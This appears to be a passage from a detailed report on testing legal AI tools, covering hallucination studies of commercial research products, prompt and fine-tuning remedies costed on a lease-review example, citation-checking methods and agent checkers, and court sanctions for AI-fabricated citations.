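Most firms will never run such a test for every task, so they will keep relying on published scores. Guha and colleagues, some of whom also built LegalBench, examine who could produce trustworthy scores and find a problem with each possible source.

Vendors have the money and technical skill to test their products, but also an interest in choosing tasks that suit them. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of queries. The company replied that it had found a rate of about 10% in its own tests, but outsiders could not explain the difference without seeing its questions. Another vendor, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94% on a test so easy that a program that only counts words gets an almost perfect score.

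Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but good test results give them an advantage over competitors, so they have reason to keep the results private. Academics are more independent, but they often lack access to commercial products and confidential documents. They also usually have to publish their test questions, which later models may be trained on. Regulators and bar associations have a public mandate but little technical expertise.

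Guha and colleagues therefore match the method to the budget. With a lot of money, an independent body could run regular tests on secret data, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done for face recognition since 1994. With less, a consortium could divide the work between universities, firms, vendors and regulators. The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference is a precedent from document review. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) recounts that the track's organisers put recall before precision because litigants often have to hand over "all" the evidence on a subject. With very little money, the best choice is a grant for one narrow test.

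The article, submitted in May 2025, reported that no public benchmark covered drafting or legal research. Harvey and Vals AI have since published benchmarks for both, but private companies run these tests, so the concern about incentives remains. Reference answers can also be a problem. Alexander reports that on nearly 40% of Thomson Reuters's 50 tasks, attorneys preferred the answer from the company's product to the expert-written one. That may reflect well on the product, but it also means that many of the "correct" answers were not the best available.

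PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that will test models on data they have never seen, though it will start with models that interpret images. NIST has also drafted guidance for organisations that want to test AI themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers choosing, running and reporting automated tests, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing one's own tests.

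Better public benchmarks would help a firm decide which two or three models to try, but they could not replace the lease test, because legal answers depend on place and time more than most medical answers do. Guha and colleagues point out that whether an X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on whether the patient is in Palo Alto or Tuscaloosa, while a full test of eviction advice might need new questions for every county every year. They would spend scarce public money first on tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, since law firms can do at least some testing themselves.

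## What to change when the results are poor

Suppose the model finds only 80% of the outright bans in the lease test. The firm's list of errors is then more useful than the score, because a remedy for one kind of error often does nothing for another. For example, a legal research subscription won't help if the model overlooked an amendment at the back of the lease.

| Kind of error | Example from the leases | Try first | If that fails |
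|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lookup | The model missed a later amendment. | Software that cuts out the relevant clauses | Separate requests for each part of the document |
| Unknown or outdated law | The model assumed a consent rule that the legislature has repealed. | The current provision, pasted into the prompt | Retrieval |
| Misapplied category | The model recorded a ban with an exception as an outright ban. | A sharper definition with a tie-breaking rule | Worked examples, then fine-tuning |
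| Overconfident answer | The clause is ambiguous, but the model chose a label. | An "unclear" label | A lawyer for the doubtful leases |

If checking the answers takes as long as doing the work, the sensible remedy is not to use the model.

### Lookups and overconfident answers

Shortening the input is the simplest fix for lookup errors, since accuracy falls with length even in newer models. A short program can search each lease for "assign", "transfer" and "sublet" and give the model three pages instead of sixty. The search will miss a clause that uses other words, such as "part with possession", so the model should read the whole lease whenever the search finds nothing. Fine-tuning also fixed lookup errors on BLT's short prompts, but ordinary software is cheaper.

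An "unclear" label is necessary but probably not enough. The models in *Commit or Abstain?* had a similar option and often chose a wrong holding anyway. The firm should include ambiguous leases in its test and count how often the model uses the label. It can also send a lawyer every lease for which repeated runs, or two different models, give different answers.

### Adding retrieval

When the firm knows which statute governs its leases, pasting in the current text is enough. Supplying the current text made a very large difference in the test on amended German statutes. Retrieval is worth adding when nobody knows in advance which authority matters. On Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 got about five times as many questions entirely right with search as without it.

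Each step of a retrieval system can go wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from commercial legal research tools.

1. The system has to work out what to search for. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a claim over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but the tool fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.
2. It searches for text that resembles the question. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, a tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept.
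3. It has to keep only the authority that applies. A question about a bankruptcy deadline produced a case on tax court deadlines, and another answer presented an overruled decision as good law.
4. The model reads the documents and writes the answer. One tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

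The fix depends on which step failed, and the list of sources these tools display helps to identify that step. If the right case is missing from the list, the search needs work. If the case is listed but the answer misstates it, a better search won't help, although a stronger model might.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Those examples come from the study behind the much-quoted error rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers, mostly at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, so they could not select only questions the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, they entered the questions into two products from Thomson Reuters and one from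 LexisNexis.

Three people graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but cited no source. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, gave the same grade as the original on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
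|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column shows that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave no usable answer. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it had no sources.

The causes of hallucination also differed. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant sources. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The tools were generally good at correcting false premises.

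Both companies disputed the results. A LexisNexis executive told Artificial Lawyer, for *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promised "not perfection" but that every linked citation would be free of hallucination, and pointed to a newer version of the product. This promise is narrow. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would keep it even if it linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case.

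Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw's product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests had found about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a third settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study used types of question that customers rarely ask. The researchers agree that their questions were deliberately hard and don't measure the error rate in everyday use. But the choice of questions can't explain the whole gap, because hallucination rates stayed high on the general research questions, some of which came from bar exam practice.

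The two sides also disagree about harm. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) argues that a wrong reference in a correct answer does little damage, since a lawyer who reads the source will notice. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. The answer depends on whether lawyers read the sources. In one set of filings that came before a federal court in October 2026, the author had relied on points of law from a Westlaw AI tool and conceded not checking them, according to *Commit or Abstain?*

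The 2024 figures are too old to describe what a subscriber would get now. LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel both came out in 2025, after the test, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*. The newest graded comparison of research products, which Vals AI published in October 2025, covers neither company, and the three products in it scored at most four points above ChatGPT with web search.

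Errors have continued with legal research platforms, though court cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found errors in April 2026 in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) counts over 400 court cases involving fabricated citations or statutes and attributes most of them to consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. This suggests that the platforms prevent fabrication, the crudest error, but part of the difference may come from how many more people use chatbots.

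### Rewriting the prompt

When the model misapplies a category, the easiest remedy is a better definition that includes the tie-breaking rules the lawyers agreed on while building the gold set. Definitions work less well when a category is hard to put into words. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) tested whether models could tell which of two historical styles of reasoning a judge had used, if either. It found that GPT-4, even with descriptions of the styles, did worse than LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned on examples that experts had labelled.

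Adding worked examples to the prompt has given poor results on legal text. Wang and colleagues had models sort sentences from judgments into six categories, with between 1 and 100 examples. In their main comparison, the examples cut LLaMA-3-8B's score from 65% to 46% and that of SaulLM-7B, a small model trained on law, from 52% to 22%. Examples helped most models on one of Ovcharov's Ukrainian tasks but made one model much worse on another.

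*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) found that, on questions about court opinions, putting 15 examples in the prompt worked best for the smallest Llama models but did not help the 70-billion-parameter model. Fifteen opinions nearly filled these models' input limit, leaving no room for more. A firm sorting leases could fit more examples by using single clauses instead of whole leases.

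For the larger models, reasoning step by step before answering worked better than examples, but it doesn't suit every model. In the study by Wang and colleagues, requiring a justification helped LLaMA-3-8B but cut the score of law-LLM, a small legal model, from 60% to 29%. Many current models reason by default, so the main risk is a prompt that prevents this, such as one that asks for only the label.

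The firm can try these changes one at a time on the 100 leases it set aside for writing the prompt. Each trial takes a few minutes and costs very little.

### What fine-tuning changes

In fine-tuning, the model predicts the label for an example, and software compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that label more likely. Developers often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on instead, which needs far less computing power.

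"Legally trained" can mean any of three procedures, which differ a great deal in what they require.

| Procedure | What the model learns from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Large amounts of legal text | WisdomInterrogatory, a Chinese legal model: 40 gigabytes of judicial material |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Questions with correct answers | LLaMA-3-8B in the study by Wang and colleagues: 2,585 labelled sentences |
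| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts at a task, with a score for each | Harvey Tenet: about 1,750 legal tasks |

The second procedure is the most relevant to a firm that needs to sort material into categories, and *Lawma* is the best-known evidence for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned two research databases on the US Supreme Court and courts of appeals into 260 classification tasks, such as identifying whether a decision overruled one of the Court's precedents. They trained small models on 70% of the cases and tested them on other cases.

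Lawma 8B, with 8 billion parameters, got 87% of the answers right. The best commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 78%, GPT-4o got 74%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 40%. The gap was wider in an earlier comparison with GPT-4, at 82% against 62%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Lawma* page. A version of Lawma with only 135 million parameters scored 77%.

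Training on law in general helped much less than training on the task. SaulLM-54B, a general model further trained on legal text, scored 47% on the same questions, four points above the original model. Guo and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 beat Chinese legal models on most tasks. A firm that buys a "legal model" shouldn't expect gains like Lawma's unless the model's training also included the kind of question the firm will ask it.

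Lawma fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on ten tasks separately, with 10 to 1,000 examples each. On seven of the ten, a few hundred examples were usually enough to match or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the examples were limited so that the most common answer in each task made up no more than half of them. In a collection where only 5% of leases contain a ban, a few hundred random examples would include very few bans.

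Fine-tuning also fixes replies in the wrong format. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), fine-tuning on ten samples cut Llama 3's share of unreadable answers to bar exam questions from 30.5% to 1.6%. The tuned models still scored below GPT-4, so they had learned how to format answers more easily than they had learned the law.

### Do tuned models still beat the newest general ones?

Nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on Lawma's questions. On LegalBench, the best score is now about six points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The same gain on Lawma's questions would bring the best general model to about 84%, just below Lawma 8B, but this is only a guess because the two tests differ.

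On narrow tasks, recent evidence still favours tuning. In the 2026 experiment on copying contract clauses, small tuned models did far better than the large commercial ones. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025) found a smaller gain when models had to mark the reasoning in negligence judgments. The specialised Thomson Small scored 7.3 F1 points above its parent model, with better precision and somewhat worse recall. Its training also included non-legal material, so the legal material may not account for the whole gain.

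Price is often the stronger reason to choose a legal model. GLM Legal scores 86.2% on the October 2026 LegalBench ranking from Vals AI, compared with 88.6% for Claude Fable 5. It costs $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 costs $10 and $50.

On long tasks, tuning gives a lead that may not last. In June 2026, Harvey and the training company Applied Compute trained the open model GLM-5.1 on legal tasks. The share of Legal Agent Benchmark criteria it met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026). By November, the general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% in Vals AI's run of the benchmark. The two runs used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

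Harvey switched to a different base model, Kimi K3, for Harvey Tenet, announced in August. The model attempted legal tasks, a second model scored each attempt against a rubric, and training made high-scoring attempts more likely. This took about 150 specialised processors for two months, or some 220,000 processor-hours. The all-pass rate rose by nine percentage points and almost doubled, which implies an increase from roughly 10% to 19%. Harvey built the benchmark and trained on tasks with the same structure, which is a reason for caution, but Tenet also improved on two outside benchmarks that were not used in training.

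Harvey's smaller project on document tables is closer to the lease job. Harvey trained the open model GLM-5.2 to extract answers from thousands of documents. The trained model scored 3.6 points higher on answer quality and 12.1 points higher on citation quality than the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per answer. It also learned to give no answer when a question did not apply to a document.

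### Upkeep and confidentiality

When the law changes, a prompt may need only one new line, while a retrieval system needs someone to keep its documents current. A tuned model needs corrected labels and another round of training, and until then it may keep applying the old rule. A firm also has to repeat the training and testing if it switches to a better base model.

Confidentiality can be a reason to tune a small open model, because a firm can run it on its own machines, whereas prompting a commercial model sends client documents to the supplier. But a model can reproduce parts of its training data, so one client's terms could appear in work for another. Harvey avoided this by using synthetic, public and expert-made data instead of customer data. A firm that tunes a model on a client's leases should use that model only for that client.

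### Choosing a remedy for the leases

In the lease project, lawyers have read 400 of the 4,000 leases for the test. About 180 of the remaining 3,600 contain an outright ban, and reading one lease takes ten minutes. The firm has four choices. Their error rates are assumed for illustration.

- It can keep the first prompt, which finds 80% of bans and wrongly flags 5% of the other leases.
- It can spend ten hours on better definitions, clause search and an "unclear" label. The new prompt finds 92% of bans and sends lawyers 8% of the other leases. Two lawyers also label 300 new leases, because the old scoring set has now influenced the prompt.
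- It can fine-tune a small model that finds 97% of bans and wrongly flags 3% of the others. To collect 100 examples of a ban, lawyers must label 2,000 leases in all, 1,600 more than they have. This option also needs 300 new leases for scoring.
- It can have lawyers read everything.

| Choice | Further lawyer hours | Bans missed | Extra hours per additional ban found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first prompt | 53 | 36 | – |
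| Improve the prompt | 177 | 13 | 5 |
| Fine-tune a small model | 389 | 3 | 21 |
| Read every lease | 600 | 0 | 70 |

The last column compares each choice with the one above it. Improving the prompt is clearly worthwhile, since it takes only five hours and could keep the client from leasing a shop it can't occupy. Fine-tuning makes sense only if a missed ban costs the client more than about 21 hours of a lawyer's time, and the table leaves out the technical work. Fine-tuning would be more worthwhile if the firm sorted similar leases every month, because it could reuse the labels.

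The zero for reading every lease is correct only if lawyers never miss a ban. If they missed one in ten, the figure would be 18. The other rows would get worse too, because lawyers also read the leases that the model flags.

The firm should choose whichever model finds more bans, because the difference in price is small. If each lease has 30,000 tokens and each reply 1,500, sorting all 3,600 leases costs about $1,350 with Claude Fable 5 and under $10 with GLM Legal. The difference is less than the cost of five hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour.

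Waiting for a better general model is a weak plan for this job, because the purchase has a closing date and the best LegalBench score is only about six points above that of GPT-4o from November 2024. Waiting makes much more sense for long documents, where the best all-pass rate on the Legal Agent Benchmark almost quadrupled between May and November 2026. A firm that wants a model to draft whole due diligence memos might reasonably postpone an expensive training project and try the next release first. Running the 300 scoring leases through a new model at Claude Fable 5's prices would cost about $110, so the firm can improve its prompt now and still switch later.

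## Checking output before it is relied on, and the duties of lawyers

A better prompt or model lowers the error rate but does not eliminate errors, so somebody has to check the answers that matter. The lawyer with the supply contract can confirm the clause number and notice period in a minute or two, because the contract is already open. Checking the court case takes longer, because the lawyer has never read it and the chatbot may have got its name, page number or meaning wrong, or invented the case.

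### Six checks for one citation

Nobody appears to have published timings for this work, so the times in the table are rough assumptions for a lawyer with a paid research subscription.

| Check | What it needs | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A citation lookup | 30 seconds |
| Does the name match the citation? | The first page of the decision | 30 seconds |
| Is the page right? | A copy with the official page numbers | 1 minute |
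| Is the quotation exact? | A text search of the decision | 1 minute |
| Does the case support the point? | A careful reading of the relevant part | 10 minutes |
| Is it still good law? | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision | 2 minutes |

That makes 15 minutes per citation, or seven and a half hours for a brief with 30 citations, including five hours of reading. A citation that fails the first check doesn't need the others, but even at GPT-5.1's error rate, only about two of the 30 would fail it.

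The first check is free for US cases. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, whose Citation Lookup page opens the case that a citation points to. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that if a lawyer pastes in a whole paragraph, the page looks up only the first citation. Developers can use a separate service to check every citation in a brief at once against more than 18 million on file.

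A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. Liu and colleagues at Princeton ran 27,949 citations from genuine appeal briefs through CourtListener, and 2,854 of them (10%) were not found. Most of these were numbers that Westlaw or Lexis assigns to decisions itself, so the lawyer has to look them up in those paid databases.

Finding the citation on the web doesn't prove that the case is real, either. Judges quote invented citations in the orders that condemn them, so a search can turn up a fake case in a genuine court document. Legal databases have had to decide how to represent these invented cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). To confirm that a case exists, the lawyer needs to open the decision itself.

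Checking a page citation can also require a subscription, because free copies of decisions often lack the publisher's page numbers. A text search is enough to show whether quoted words appear in the decision, but the lawyer should also read the sentence after the quotation in case it contains an exception.

Only the fifth check takes legal skill. The lawyer has to find out whether the passage is the court's own holding, one party's argument or a dissent, and whether the facts are close enough to the client's to matter. A ruling that allowed termination after three late deliveries of fresh fish may not help a client who buys machine parts.

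Commercial research subscriptions include citators for the last check, but CourtListener has no equivalent yet. Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to label. When a citator flags a decision, a lawyer still needs to read the later case, because that court may have rejected the decision on a point other than the one the lawyer is citing.

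A draft can pass all six checks and still hurt the client in ways that only a lawyer who knows the case will notice. Hicks describes a test by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or dropped strong arguments that earlier filings had made.

### How well automatic checkers work

LePhantomCite, a test set by Liu and colleagues, can help show whether a model could do the reading that takes up most of the time in checking. It contains 1,300 short excerpts. The researchers took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They used the five kinds of error they had seen in real filings, from non-existent cases to misstated holdings. The other 300 are models' statements of a case's central holding, and 258 of those are wrong.

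The researchers tested agents on 390 of the excerpts. The agents could look up citations on CourtListener, read the decisions and search the web, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows the two agents that performed best, one built on GPT-5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
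| Wrong names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pages found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were real errors (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |

The GPT-5 agent found more errors, but most of its flags were false alarms. Three out of four of Claude Code's flags were correct, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Access to sources helped a great deal, since GPT-5 without tools found only 58.2% of the errors.

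Five of the six agents were worst at finding wrong page numbers, and none found much more than half of them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the free databases, because a fifth of the decisions the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other four fifths had both, and two agents with access to the same database scored 52.8% and 3.6%.

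Missing cases also caused false alarms. The excerpts cited 132 genuine cases that CourtListener could not find. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, the GPT-5 agent 25% and Claude Code 11%. Claude Code did better because it searched for the decision by its content when a search for the cited number failed, though this does not check the number.

The GPT-5 agent sometimes used a riskier method. It accepted one citation after finding it in another federal court document. The case was real, but by the same reasoning the agent would have accepted an invented case that a judge had quoted in a sanctions order.

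The planted errors differ from a chatbot's errors in ways that affect the scores. The researchers made non-existent citations by inventing law reports, and these are easier to spot than citations to a plausible volume and page of a real series. Their altered quotations swap one or two words for synonyms, so some of the errors the agents missed would do little harm. Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts, which typically cite two cases. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations, and the GPT-5 agent already used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. A firm using such an agent should probably give it one citation at a time.

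### What gets past a checker

Suppose a firm files 100 briefs a year with 30 citations each, all drafted by a model that invents or misnames cases as often as GPT-5.1 did (6.57% of citations). About 197 of the 3,000 citations would be false. A checker that finds 80% of them would leave about 39. If those were spread at random, about a third of the briefs would still be filed with at least one false citation.

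The GPT-5 agent found every planted error of these two kinds, so a good agent might leave fewer than 39. But the 197 do not include false quotations or misstated holdings, which were harder for the agents to find.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for the firm than the test scores suggest, because about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, nearly four times the rate in this example. If the agents flagged sound citations as often as they did in the test, and each flag concerned a different citation, the GPT-5 agent would wrongly flag roughly 1,100 of the firm's 2,803 sound citations, and Claude Code about 180. Only about one in eight of the GPT-5 agent's flags would point to a real error, and lawyers who keep opening flagged cases and finding nothing wrong may stop opening them.

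An ordinary lookup is therefore the better tool for the first two checks. It would return about 300 genuine citations as not found, which somebody could look up by hand in a day. An agent is more useful as a second check on quotations and holdings, where it can flag problems that a lawyer missed. It can't replace the lawyer's own reading, since even the GPT-5 agent missed one misstated holding in six.

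### How well lawyers catch a model's errors

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of how many errors lawyers catch in a model's draft. This is a serious gap, because every professional rule on the subject assumes that a lawyer who checks will find the mistakes. The available evidence is indirect.

Lawyers miss small errors in their own work, even in briefs filed in federal courts of appeals, where one would expect careful proofreading. The LePhantomCite agent flagged some passages in such briefs that the researchers had not altered, and 17 of those turned out to be slips by the original human authors. One brief cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276, and another quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the decision had "jurisdiction of all". The slips are mostly harmless, but a wrong digit in a citation looks the same whether a lawyer or a model wrote it.

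Some lawyers don't check their work even after someone points out the errors. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The lawyer chaired the subcommittee on AI at a firm with a written policy and over 200 trained staff, so inexperience doesn't explain the failure. The judge ordered the lawyer, not the firm, to pay $2,500.

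Lawyers commonly blame a lack of time for not checking AI-generated citations, and Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which they did so. The excuse is poor but probably honest, since a careful check of a brief drafted in a few minutes can take a working day.

Fluent writing may also make readers less careful. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* argues that a misreading of genuine cases, or the omission of an important one, is harder to detect than a fake case because the answer still reads well and cites real sources. This is plausible, but the article does not measure it. The closest measurement is from the Redgrave document-review study, in which the expert moved about a tenth of the disputed labels towards the software's answer after seeing its reasoning, rightly or wrongly.

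A reviewer can reduce this effect by reading the source before the model's account of it. The lawyer opens the cited case, writes a sentence on what the court decided, and only then reads the model's claim. People who label gold sets work blind to avoid the same effect.

A firm can test its reviewers as well as the model. It can plant ten errors in a draft, such as a wrong page reference or a reversed holding, and count how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds all ten could still be missing up to a quarter of such errors. Finding all of about 30 planted errors would lower that limit to a tenth.

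### What the rules require

Lawyers were responsible for their citations long before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. Newer guidance mostly explains how that duty applies to AI.

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, did this in Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. It advises that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and that managing lawyers must set clear policies on the use of generative AI. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract. This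 is close to the lease test, so a firm that has run a good test can justify reading only some of the 4,000 leases.

The opinion also suggests that tools designed for lawyers may need less checking, but that advice is now outdated. The federal appeals court that found errors in a CoCounsel brief in April 2026 warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

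Testing the tool in advance is not enough for authorities cited to a court, as the English High Court made clear in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*. The President of the King's Bench Division and Mr Justice Johnson decided the two cases together on 6 June 2025. In the first, a barrister's written submissions relied on five authorities that the other side said were fake. The client's solicitor called them "cosmetic errors", according to the Public Defender Service's *Exercise Caution when Using AI in Case Work*.

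According to Edge's (2025) summary of the ruling for the barristers' chambers 11KBW, lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. The court had no reason to suspect the solicitor of deliberately submitting false material, but still referred the matter to the solicitors' regulator. It wanted the regulator to examine how the solicitor had responded to the complaint and what the solicitor had done to check the barrister's competence.

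A lawyer who relies on a search engine for research can cite a case invented by a language model without having chosen to use one. In November 2026, two High Court judges called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a non-existent case "unsatisfactory". The citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

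Several US states have proposed or adopted rules that put this duty in writing. *Commit or Abstain?* describes two proposals. The State Bar of California would amend its rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. In Texas, anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Florida has changed its court rules to require that filings verify the existence and accurate citation of their authorities, according to UNC Law Library. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule about AI but decided against it.

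These rules add little to lawyers' existing duties. Their main effect may be on people who represent themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. They would at least see the warning before signing. But they often lack access to a paid database, so a rule can require a check they can't complete. This is less of a problem in Canada, where one free database, CanLII, holds decisions from all the country's courts and is generally complete for cases after 2001.

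### Sanctions since *Mata v. Avianca*

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal trial court in Manhattan wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court.

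More recent penalties are often similar in size. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities in one brief, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility, and was not fined, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A California lawyer received a heavier penalty in a Massachusetts insurance case after citing fictitious cases and holdings in three filings. The judge barred the lawyer from the case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

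How lawyers respond after someone spots the error affects the penalty. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. The court said it might have imposed lighter penalties if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first moved to correct the filing.

Lawyers have stronger reasons to check output than avoiding a fine, such as the risk of suspension, a lost case or a lawsuit from a client. Vaquill counted 158 US decisions involving lawyers that recorded a sum of money, and the median was $3,000. Checking a 30-citation brief takes seven and a half hours, which would cost $2,250 at $300 an hour. Because the chance of getting caught is modest, a lawyer who considered only the fine might conclude that checking isn't worth the money.

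### Why the tracker is not an error rate

Most of these cases appear in a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in April 2025. MPR News (2025) reported that it had 206 cases that July. It had grown to 2,203 by October 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a separate British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

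These totals do not measure how often AI gets the law wrong. An error rate requires the number of filings prepared with AI, and nobody has that figure. The count of errors is also incomplete, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. It usually omits fake citations that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before the judge ruled.

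The count can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose judges comment in writing on half of the AI-assisted documents that contain a fake citation. If people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 1% contain a fake, the tracker gains 500 cases. If they file 300,000 the next year and only 0.5% contain a fake, it gains 750.

The same caution applies to the recent fall in cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which fits the very low rates of invented statutes in the newest models. But lawyers may also be checking more, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database. Misstated holdings are less likely to be counted, because a judge has to read the cited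 case to notice one.

By Vaquill's count on 12 October, 885 of the 1,492 US cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. It is a mistake to describe the list as one of sanctioned lawyers, because most of the cases did not involve lawyers and only 116 of the 587 that did led to a professional sanction.

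The list also cannot show which tool is safest. Of the 587 decisions involving lawyers, 117 name the tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product made for lawyers. ChatGPT may appear more often only because more people use it.

Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That is fair relative to the number of documents courts receive, but it doesn't show how risky an unchecked AI draft is. Finding out would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If 1% of filings contained a fake citation, reliably detecting that the rate had halved between two years would take about 4,700 filings from each year.
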